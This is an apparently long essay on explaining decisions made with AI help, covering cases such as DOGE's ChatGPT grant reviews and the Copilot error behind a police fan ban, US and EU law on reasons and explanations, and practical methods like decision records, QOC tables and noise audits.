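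On this political reading, DOGE used ChatGPT as cover for a decision it had largely already made. Fox's own testimony supports this. He said he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and in his question he didn't ask for any reason to keep one.

ChatGPT's rationales concealed that nobody had examined the grants one by one. McDonald received a spreadsheet with a different reason in each row, and he could easily have assumed that a person had considered each grant and written the reason for it. The rationales did not hide the political motive, because nobody was keeping it secret. The president's orders were public, and DOGE announced on social media that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Fox also defended the classifications under oath when he could have disowned them.

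### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in a European competition. Three weeks earlier, the city's safety advisory group had decided that no Maccabi supporters should attend. Such groups bring together the council, the police and others to advise on safety at large events. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that West Midlands Police had the most influence on the decision.

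The police had grounds for concern. In early September, they received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. At first they still planned to admit the away supporters. There had been serious disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam the year before, and the police changed their minds after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had policed that match, and after reading official Dutch reports about the disorder.

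On 9 October, the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale. A senior commander replied the next day with a letter that contained several false or exaggerated claims about Amsterdam. The group decided on the ban on 16 October. After criticism from the government and the public, it met again on 24 October to reconsider the ban, and the police wrote a longer report for that meeting. They stated in the report that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had not played each other.

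*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccuracies in the report, including the West Ham match. The police had written that Maccabi fans threw innocent members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force had already assessed Dutch reports that confirmed this.

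The police had also written that the Dutch deployed 5,000 officers. The Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The police's own notes of the call recorded about 2,000 in Amsterdam.

### What the chief constable told MPs

On 1 December 2025, the committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the West Ham match had come from. He said it was the result of "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had found it through an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told the MPs that he had a note on the subject and that the force had got to the bottom of it. He said that the force did not use AI and that the error had come from a Google search.

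Guildford gave Cooke's inspectors the same assurance. Another person at the force told them that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", something the system had made up. On 12 January, Guildford wrote to the committee to confirm that the match had come from Copilot and to apologise. He said he had believed his earlier answer, which he had based on advice.

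The committee accepted that Guildford had not intended to mislead it. It had seen evidence that Copilot was used without authorisation and that nobody had at first told him or the assistant chief constable who gave evidence with him. But people inside the force had disclosed it by 6 January. MPs had asked Guildford specifically about AI five weeks earlier, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out before he returned. He seems to have believed the explanation he gave, unlike the loan consultants who masked a system's decisions.

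### What Copilot contributed to the ban

The West Ham match first appeared in the report a week after the original ban, so it can't have caused the ban. It also added little to the case for keeping the ban, because in the sentence Cooke quotes, the police named the fixture but didn't mention any trouble at it.

Cooke attributes only the West Ham match to AI. The committee, writing a month later, thinks that AI played a larger part. It saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and it traces some of the information in the letter of 10 October to an AI search. Since the police sent that letter before the ban, AI may have influenced the decision. The committee doesn't say which claims came from Copilot and which ones officers misheard or exaggerated.

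There is also evidence that the group could have reached the same decision without AI. Cooke found the main police briefing on 7 October broadly accurate, and the briefing on 16 October, just before the group decided, did not repeat the letter's errors. But he points out that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

Both Cooke and the committee concluded that the police had shown *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Much of the evidence for this does not involve Copilot. The force spoke to the Dutch police but apparently not to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted local Jewish representatives only after it had recommended the ban, although a national Jewish security organisation had warned that it could not speak for them. Some material in the written report had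 bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no role in preparing it.

Copilot seems to have supplied false details for a case that the police were already making. People are less likely to check a claim that fits their expectations, whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague. "AI hallucination" explains where the West Ham match came from, but not why nobody looked up the fixture. If the force had offered hallucination as the whole explanation, it would have drawn attention away from the other errors.

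The committee also considered a political explanation. Two councillors on the advisory group had campaigned against the match. The committee could not conclude that political pressure had caused the ban, but could not confidently rule out political influence. Cooke left the councillors' role for a later report. He found no evidence that political interference or antisemitism had influenced individual officers.

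After the decision, the police gave a narrower account of the reasons for it. The recording of the 16 October meeting shows that the supporters' expected behaviour was only one of several factors on which the group based its advice. The force's press release that day mentioned previous violence and hate crime but not the threat to the supporters or the likelihood of protests. The operation's commander later told his officers that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans".

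The force told Cooke that it had left the other factors out of the press release to avoid raising local tension. He judged the imbalance careless rather than deliberate. The force had reduced a mixed set of reasons to a single one and didn't need AI to do so, although an officer told the inspectors that some of its media messages drew on the inaccurate written report.

### The two decisions compared

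| | Humanities grants | Ban on Maccabi supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria | The president's orders targeted DEI, and Fox turned this into a question for ChatGPT | The advisory group had to judge public safety, and the police assessed the risk |
| Who could state them | Fox, though not consistently; McDonald could not explain why some grants survived | Police commanders, who later emphasised one reason out of several |
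| What people recorded | The question and answers for each grant, but not all of the officials' messages | The advisory group's meetings, but not the call with the Dutch police |
| Who knew about the AI | Fox and Cavanaugh, but not McDonald | Some officers, but at first not the chief constable |

AI affected the criteria in one case and the facts in the other. Fox let ChatGPT decide what DEI meant, and the meaning seems to have varied slightly from one grant to the next. In Birmingham, the test was public safety throughout, but Copilot supplied false information about the past. Factual errors like this are easier to catch, because anyone can look up whether West Ham played Maccabi Tel Aviv. There is no comparable record for checking whether a Dutch colonial house relates to DEI.

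How much Cooke could establish depended on what people had recorded at the time and kept. Recordings of the advisory group's meetings allowed him to establish that the police had briefed it more accurately in person than in writing. He could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said on 1 October, because nobody recorded the call and the officer who took notes by hand threw them away after turning them into an email. That email and conflicting accounts are the only remaining evidence of the most important conversation in the case.

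Even where the evidence existed, outsiders needed considerable power to get it. The government released the spreadsheets only after the grant recipients obtained a court order. Cooke's team interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. A scholar with one cancelled grant, or a supporter who wanted to know why he couldn't buy a ticket, could not have done either.

Outsiders would naturally ask McDonald and Guildford about AI, but neither could have answered correctly at the time. The information came from people closer to the work, namely Fox, who had typed the question himself, and a member of the police force whom Cooke does not name.

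## What the law requires an organisation to be able to say

Without a court order or a parliamentary inquiry, people who want to know why an organisation refused them depend on a legal duty to give reasons, if one applies. Such a duty can require the organisation to give a reason, to settle on that reason when it makes the decision, to give the real reason, or to explain the reason well enough for the person to challenge the decision. Most rules require only some of these.

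Suppose a playwright applies to a public arts agency for a grant to live on while writing. An officer consults a chatbot, as the foundation's committee member did, and finds its criticism convincing. The officer then signs a refusal letter, citing the budget as the reason and not mentioning the chatbot.

### Reasons fixed at the time of the decision

If this were a US federal agency, it would have to defend the refusal on the grounds it gave when it decided. The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, a financial regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no dishonesty but refused to let them exchange these shares for new ones on the same terms as other shareholders. They could get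 back only what they had paid, plus 4% interest.

The Commission said it was applying principles that judges had developed for trustees. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, that the agency's long experience with reorganisations justified a stricter rule. The Court accepted that the Commission could have made such a rule, but rejected the argument because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it decided.

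*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that an appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. The Supreme Court treated agencies differently because Congress had left some decisions to them alone, and a court can't make those decisions for them.

If the playwright showed that the budget was sound, the agency couldn't then defend its decision by citing an unwritten rule against funding two plays from the same town. The agency therefore has a good reason to find out its real grounds before it sends the letter. But if the budget is weak, a court would probably uphold the decision. It would check that the agency gave the weak budget as its reason at the time and that the evidence supports it. It would not normally ask whether the officer or the chatbot had thought of that reason.

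### A reason that somebody went looking for

Courts sometimes reject a reason because it wasn't the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the reason that the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, gave for deciding to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But he had begun work on the question roughly a week after taking office, and nothing in the files suggested that he had that law in mind.

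His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question and saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". He first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data. Eventually Ross himself contacted the attorney general, and the Justice Department sent a request that drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff.

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the voting-rights reason, the only one Ross had given, "seems to have been contrived". It sent the decision back to his department without ruling that the question itself was unlawful. It also confirmed that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, including political ones. Courts can look into officials' thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

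This ruling would probably not help the playwright. An officer who sincerely believes the chatbot's criticism is not acting in bad faith, even if the officer can't explain the criticism. A letter that cites the budget and leaves out a second reason would usually survive a legal challenge too.

The evidence against Ross included more than 12,000 pages of internal material, much of which existed because his staff had to ask other people to supply a reason for his decision. A policy director could now do some of that searching in a private conversation with a chatbot, and the agency's files might contain only the finished reason.

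Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now accuse officials of pretext and draw courts into endless disputes. The majority also thought that courts should rarely review so extensive a record, so most agencies' reasons will never face this test.

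### When a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such a decision have the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

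The playwright's refusal may fall under these rules even though a human officer signed it, because of the ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA about her data. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

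The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which produces the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to do so. The German bank whose consultants couldn't explain its lending system was in much the same position.

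So a human signature is not always enough to avoid Article 22. But the case concerned a numerical score that one company calculated and another used. A chatbot's list of weaknesses is less obviously a decision, and the officer may have considered it carefully.

The playwright would also need evidence of how strongly the agency relied on the chatbot. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders use SCHUFA scores. When staff consult a chatbot informally, probably nobody has counted how often they follow its advice. The youth theatre that the foundation refused couldn't use these rights, because only individuals have them.

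### What an explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU set out what people can demand. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", which explained neither the refusal nor the contradiction.

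The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the system used. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it must still explain the decision when the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

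Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see and can also check the company's explanation. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. An organisation that used a language model to make such a decision would be unwise to copy the model's stated reasons, which may leave out something that affected its answer. It could instead change one detail of the application at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and report which details changed the model's answer.

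If Article 22 applied, the playwright might learn from the explanation that the chatbot gave the budget more weight than the script. But the explanation would cover only the automated step, so it would not show whether the officer had looked at the budget or would have refused the grant anyway.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. A consultant who hid a lending system's role would be withholding information that this article entitles the customer to have.

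The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets essential public benefits. The right would probably not cover a decision about a grant to write a play.

Other duties would help an organisation give such an explanation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems must automatically record events while they run. Organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must be designed so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output.

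These requirements address several of the problems at the hospital and the accounting firm, but the six-month minimum for keeping logs is short. The theatre came back to the foundation after a year, and an organisation that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Together with Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an online copy of the amended provision on dates, it gives this timetable:

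| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and oversight for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and oversight for AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The postponement does not mention Article 86, so on its wording the right to an explanation has applied since August. It may be hard to use in practice, because the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2030. A rejected job applicant could cite Article 86 today and the employer could reply that its system isn't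 yet subject to the Act, and the wording would support both arguments.

The amendment also weakened a duty that applies well beyond high-risk systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

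### Staff who use a chatbot on their own initiative

Suppose a recruiter pastes ten CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whom to interview. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the chatbot's developer may not have intended it for that purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act as adopted in 2024, an organisation takes on the developer's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It is unclear whether a single employee's request would count as such a change.

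*Article 86* applies to a "deployer", a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority". An employer that had banned chatbots could argue that it was not using one, and the applicant could reply that the recruiter was doing the employer's work. But neither argument matters until the applicant finds out that the recruiter used a chatbot, and the employer can't tell them if it doesn't know.

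The European rules on automated decisions therefore require the most detailed explanations, but mainly for systems with a known role. Other European rules still apply to the recruiter. The CJEU notes in the SCHUFA judgment that any organisation that processes personal data must do so lawfully and be able to show that it does. An employer that doesn't know where its applicants' CVs went would struggle to show this, but the duty doesn't require it to say why it rejected someone.

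The American rules apply whatever tool an official used, but they don't require the agency to explain the tool. The humanities grants ruling, which dealt directly with informal use, stops an agency from disowning a chatbot's reason after adopting it, but doesn't require staff to understand the reason before adopting it.

### Whether these duties preserve understanding

Supporters of duties to give reasons argue that officials think harder if they know they will have to defend their decisions. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court in *Chenery* that courts cannot review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it. Such a duty can also affect what the government does, as in the citizenship case, where the 2020 census went ahead without the citizenship question after the ruling.

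Justice Hugo Black dissented in *Chenery* and doubted that the Commission would gain anything by explaining itself again. He found it "difficult to imagine how more words or different words" could make its purpose any clearer. What happened next partly supports his view. In its second decision in the case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), the Supreme Court said that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the result.

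The result alone doesn't show who was right. The Commission re-examined the problem before writing its new reasons, so it may have understood its own rule better by 1947. It may equally have kept its earlier decision and found a better argument for it. Either way, its staff had to work out that argument themselves, whereas an agency that lost a case today could ask a chatbot for several new rationales the same day.

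A duty to say what would have changed the result is harder to satisfy with good writing alone. If the agency tells the playwright that a balanced budget would have won the grant, the playwright can submit one next year and see whether it wins.

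## What keeps a decision explainable

An agency that makes this promise has to know, when it signs the refusal, that it is refusing because of the budget. Several working habits make it more likely that the agency will know this. They all take time, which most organisations hoped to save by using AI, and for most of these habits the evidence comes from studies designed to test something else.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

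After talking to a chatbot, the foundation's committee member can't easily tell what she would have thought without it, and a week later she may not remember which points were hers. She can guard against both problems by first reading the application and briefly writing down her provisional decision, her main reason, and what would change her mind. After using the chatbot, she notes what she changed and why. If she starts by asking the chatbot for a summary instead, the summary will shape what she notices in the application.

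All the physicians in the dermatology experiment judged first, so it can't show whether doing so protects people from a model's mistakes. The hospital's radiologists in all three departments also judged first, but only the lung specialists did much with the disagreements that followed. Writing down a first judgement preserves an independent opinion, but people still need time to find out why the AI's answer differs from it.

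A member who reads all forty applications at half an hour each needs twenty hours. The foundation could save time by having members read only a sample, as long as it chooses the sample at random. If members read only the applications the AI rates as borderline, they will never see the ones it confidently misjudged.

The rule is also easy to evade. A busy member can write "looks fine", or fill in her first judgement after reading the AI's draft. A form that locks the first entry before showing the draft prevents her from filling it in late, but she can still write "looks fine". Some people may also defend a first opinion more stubbornly once they have written it down.

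### Fifty years of writing reasons down

A *decision record* is a note, written when a decision is made, that states the question, the options, the criteria and the reason for the choice. It captures the reasons before people forget them or leave. Designers and programmers have experimented with such records for decades under the name *design rationale*.

One of the earliest methods is the issue-based information system, or IBIS, which Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* to support political planning. According to an abstract on CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, the main elements include issues, positions, arguments and questions of fact, and government agencies were trying out three manual versions. In the theatre's case, the issue would be whether to fund it, with "yes" and "no" as the positions.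 "The budget leaves out hall hire" would be an argument for "no", and whether it does is a question of fact that somebody can settle by checking the budget.

*Questions, Options, and Criteria* (MacLean, Young and colleagues, 1991) introduced a notation usually called QOC. Questions identify the main issues, options are possible answers, and criteria are the grounds for comparing them. In IBIS, someone can object to the theatre's weak budget and never mention anyone else's. In QOC, each criterion applies to every option, so a missing or inconsistent assessment is easier to spot. MacLean and colleagues describe the result as a "coproduct" of design, not a record of the process, so it needn't show who thought of what, or when.

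Programmers later adopted a lighter format, the *architecture decision record*, which Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. It is a short text file that records a decision, its status, its context and its consequences. In an example from *One Size Fits All?* (2026), a team that needs food data for an app decides to use an outside service instead of building its own database, to avoid having to maintain one.

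In *A Rational Design Process*, a software paper from the 1980s, Parnas and Clements argue that nobody designs software rationally, because customers don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge late, and designers arrive with favourite ideas. Their advice, which seems at first to be just what an organisation should avoid, is to "fake it" by producing the documents that a rational process would have produced. They point out that mathematicians do the same when they publish a polished proof instead of the tortured first version.

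The designers write down every alternative they rejected and why. If they lack a piece of information, they note the gap where that information belongs. A decision doesn't count as made until it is in the documents. The team then has to work from those documents, which gives people a reason to correct any errors in them.

The comparison with proofs works less well for a grant refusal. A reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone discovered it, but the theatre wants to know what led the committee to refuse the grant, and a tidied account may leave that out. The foundation can rewrite its reasons for clarity, but it should also keep a record of its first judgements and the options it rejected.

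### Why people stopped keeping the records

Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale*, ask why papers describing systems for recording rationale far outnumber papers describing successes with them. One answer is that recording rationale makes work for the writer but benefits somebody else, perhaps years later. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* adds that designers are often delighted to explain their designs to one another but find documenting them dull. People also tend to be busiest solving a problem when their reasons would be most worth recording.

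Horner and Atwood note that people may deliberately leave out reasons that others could use against them. For example, a committee might prefer not to record an unwritten rule against funding two theatres in one town.

Readers were often disappointed too. In Karsenty's study of design evaluation meetings, cited by Horner and Atwood, questions about rationale were by far the most common, but the documents answered only 41% of them. A writer can't foresee everything a later reader will ask. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues had already identified the need to organise such records by their relevance to the task at hand in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991). Branham, Harrison and McCrickard go further in *Making Design Rationale Matter*, arguing that design rationale research became irrelevant because it ignored the practical settings it was meant for.

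Records also go out of date. According to *Lore* (2026), architecture decision records routinely do, because they are separate files that somebody has to update by hand. They also miss the small decisions, which are far more numerous. *Lore* proposes putting reasons in the comment that programmers attach to each change, where they stay permanently. A grants office could similarly record each score and the reason for it on the same form.

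Even careful records can leave out the earlier decisions they depend on. In *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026) looked for earlier decisions whose reversal would force a team to review a later one. In 16 of 58 such cases, the later record didn't refer to the earlier decision. For example, the ninth record for a British government publishing tool assumes that the application has its own database, but doesn't mention the second record, where the team decided this.

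AI can help identify these dependencies. One open model found about 85% of them, and about two thirds of its suggestions were right. But two Claude models had decided which dependencies were real, and the independent human annotator checked only 32 of them, and only for whether the records referred to them, so the figures largely measure agreement between models. They are still good enough to suggest that, before changing a policy, an organisation could ask a model which past decisions relied on it and have a person check the list.

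### A grant refusal, recorded badly and well

Suppose the member who remembers the other theatre is right. The committee marks each criterion out of ten, and compares the youth theatre with a community garden, the lowest-scoring project that it funded:

| Criterion | Weight | Youth theatre | Community garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to local people | 0.5 | 7 | 6 |
| Soundness of the budget | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
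| Applicant's experience | 0.25 | 7 | 8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.25** | **6.00** |

The theatre scored higher than the garden, and their budgets got the same mark. The committee could still record the refusal in either of these ways:

| | Weak entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Youth theatre application | Should the youth theatre get one of our twelve grants? |
| Options | Fund or refuse | Fund it instead of the garden; refuse it |
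| Criteria | Assessed against our published criteria | Theatre 6.25, garden 6.00. Both got 4 for budget. |
| Reason | Financial planning was not sufficiently robust | We funded another theatre in the same town last year and wanted to spread the money. Our guidance doesn't mention this. |
| What would have changed it | A stronger budget | The same project in another town. A better budget would not have. |
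| AI's part | AI tools supported the assessment | The first reader wrote "fund" before using a chatbot. The chatbot listed missing hall hire as one of six weaknesses. She checked, found it was missing, and lowered the budget mark from 6 to 4. Chat saved. |
| Disagreement | None recorded | One member of five wanted to fund the theatre |

The weak entry is the old "budget unconvincing" in more professional language, and an auditor would see nothing odd in it. A member could write the usable entry in about ten minutes, and a new chair could use it to answer the theatre's question.

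The record would also embarrass the foundation by showing that the committee was about to refuse an applicant under a rule it had never published. If the committee writes the record before the decision is final, it can still add the rule to its guidance for next year or fund the theatre instead of the garden. Some committees would rather not write the record that early, because it could expose problems like this.

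Scores alone would not be enough to explain a decision. In *QOC DAO*, Jansen and Verdot (2025) recommend QOC for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on proposals with digital tokens. When a DAO rejects a request for money, the applicant sees only the tally and can't tell whether voters disliked the idea, the plan, the budget or the timing. Scores for each criterion would usually show which. In the theatre's case, they would show only that something other than the criteria had decided the outcome, and somebody would still have to write down what it was.

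The foundation needs all seven entries for close calls and for any decision that departs from the scores. For a clear refusal, the score sheet and one sentence may be enough.

### Letting a model fill in the criteria

A language model can produce a complete QOC table in seconds, which would remove most of the work that made people give up on such records. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, Jansen and Pehlke (2025) had seven models assess 102 real investment proposals to a DAO this way. In their method, AI agents can suggest the criteria, weight them and score each option. The DAO's members had approved 70 of the proposals, while the small open model OSS-20b approved 97 and GPT-5 approved 27.

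The same proposals can thus receive very different decisions, each with a neat table of criteria and scores. Jansen and Pehlke accept that the scores still come from reasoning nobody can see, and they call the boundary between that reasoning and the visible table the "explainability barrier". In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) likewise say they aim only to add a process on top of the model that people can trace, not to make its internal computations transparent.

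Jansen and Pehlke also ranked the models by penalty points. A model got ten points for approving a proposal that the members had rejected, and one for rejecting a proposal that they had approved. GPT-5 had the lowest total, 76. Rejecting every proposal would have given a total of only 70, so the ranking measures caution more than judgement.

A year later, for *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) trained five models of different sizes to reason in QOC before answering. The smallest model got all its sums right on 2 of 100 test questions, and the largest on 95. Another AI model, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained versions' answers in 98 of 100 cases for the smallest size and 61 for the largest.

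An organisation could use a spreadsheet to get the sums right every time, so it would be more useful to know whether the scores actually led to the recommendation. A model, like a committee, could favour one option from the start and choose scores to fit, and the arithmetic would still be correct. One test would be to change the facts behind one criterion and see whether only that score changes. Jansen tested neither this nor whether people understood a decision better after reading the table.

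For now, it seems safer for people to set the weights and give the marks, and for the model to suggest arguments they may have missed.

### Understanding or only the paperwork

AI can also write the record after people have decided. For *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) built a tool that drafts architecture decision records from meeting transcripts, and tried it on four student projects and one research project. Senior architects found 23 decisions in the transcripts, and the drafts covered about 18 of them. In 51 of 55 ratings, project members said that a draft had helped them remember what they had decided.

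These people already knew the projects, which probably helped them spot the tool's mistakes. The tool recorded a few tentative ideas as firm decisions. It also wrote that one team's online game should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had said so at the meeting, and the tool had taken the figures from another project's record. A programmer who joined a year later would have had no reason to doubt them and might have designed the system around them.

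Reasons that a model works out without a transcript are even riskier. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models to supply reasons for 100 software decisions that experts had explained on public forums. The models reproduced 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, but only about 27% of what they wrote matched an expert's argument. Most of the rest was sensible, and at most about 3% was potentially misleading.

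The extra arguments are useful to someone still choosing a design, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know why a team chose it, because roughly three in four of the reasons are ones nobody gave at the time. The experts may have had some of them in mind without writing them down, but a reader can't tell which. The models were also older, and newer ones may write better arguments, though these wouldn't necessarily be closer to what the team was thinking.

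Gupta and Feitosa (2026) found in *Context Matters* that models draft better records when they can see the previous three to five. That should make the drafts more consistent with a team's earlier choices. It may also make them easier to approve without thinking, because they read as if the team wrote them.

*DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (2025) observes that documenting a decision often triggers further reflection. If so, some of the value of a record comes from writing it, and a team that only approves drafts will miss it. The foundation's committee would probably never have noticed the two equal budget marks if a chatbot had written "financial planning was not sufficiently robust" and the chair had clicked "accept".

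An AI-written record can therefore replace missing paperwork and remind people of a decision they once understood, but it can't show that anybody understands the decision now. A colleague could check by taking the record away and asking the person who signed it a question the record doesn't answer, such as whether the committee would have funded the theatre if the garden had withdrawn.

This suggests that people should write down why they made a decision and what would have changed it, and leave the transcribing, searching and cross-checking to AI. Models are already fairly good at some of the checking. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models compared 980 decision records with the software that was supposed to follow them. The models were accurate when a decision was explicit and its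 effects were visible in the code, but less reliable otherwise.

### Comparing colleagues and checking the weights

An organisation can run a small noise audit that includes its AI assistants to find out whether colleagues would decide the same case differently, which the record of a single decision can't show. It might give five old files to four officers, who work separately and use their own accounts. Each officer writes down a decision and a reason before consulting the assistant, and again afterwards. If the officers agree less after using their assistants, the assistants are adding noise. If they agree more, a manager should check whether they have moved closer to the written criteria or just to one another.

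At 45 minutes a file, this takes 15 hours of staff time. It works best with close calls, since everyone will agree about hopeless applications. Five files are enough to reveal a serious disagreement but too few to explain it. Staff who know it's a test may also be more careful than usual.

Explaining it requires many more decisions. After five rounds, the foundation would have about 200, enough to estimate roughly the weight it gave each of its three criteria. It could then compare these estimates with the published weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter. The study of human rights rulings and credit files suggests that such an estimate can reveal differences that accuracy figures don't show.

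But the regression uses only what is in the spreadsheet, so it could detect the unwritten rule about theatres only if someone had added a column for recent grants in the same town and enough applicants had been in that position. Reading the refusals that scored higher than a funded project would be quicker, and might reveal the rule after one round.

If the estimated and written weights differ, the organisation has to decide which to change. Past decisions may reflect prejudice, or good judgement that the written guidance lacks. Giving an AI assistant the written policy may not correct its weights, as the credit study showed, so it's worth estimating them again afterwards.

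### Regular work without the system

Staff can keep their skills by handling some files entirely without AI. They should do the whole job, including comparing the applicant with others and writing the letter, because they would need those skills to reconstruct a decision. New staff probably need a longer period of working this way before they start using the assistant.

The accountants' slow recovery after they lost their software suggests that people can relearn a task by practising it. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no lasting loss among doctors who had kept doing much of the work themselves. Neither case shows how much practice is enough. If the foundation set aside one application in ten, its five members would share four files a round, which is very little practice. It might be better for two members to assess ten files each and report to the others.

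Working without the system is slower, and the results may be worse. In a hospital, that could harm patients, so doctors may have to practise on old cases whose outcome is known. Managers could also defeat the purpose by choosing easy files, or by never comparing the unaided work with anything, so that nobody notices if the unaided work is getting worse.

### Someone who can defend the decision unaided

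Before the foundation sends a refusal, it can name one person who has to defend the decision without notes or a chatbot. A colleague who has read the application plays the applicant for ten minutes and asks why the same budget mark didn't rule out the garden, what the best argument for funding the theatre is, and what the chatbot contributed. If the defender can't answer, the committee looks at the application again.

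This addresses cases where everyone assumes somebody else knows the reasons. The best evidence comes from the studies of seed sorters and investment bankers, who understood their systems better where colleagues questioned their work. Neither study tested a formal rule.

The person who has to defend a decision must have read the application and have the power to change the result. Otherwise, naming them on the letter only determines who gets blamed. The case of the humanities endowment's acting chair showed that a name alone is not enough.

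Defending all 28 refusals would take each person involved nearly five hours. The foundation could instead draw five at random after the committee has decided, so that members have to be ready to defend any of the 28. An articulate member may still defend a decision using reasons that played no part in it. The colleague questioning her should therefore have a copy of her first judgement and ask about anything in her defence that doesn't match it.
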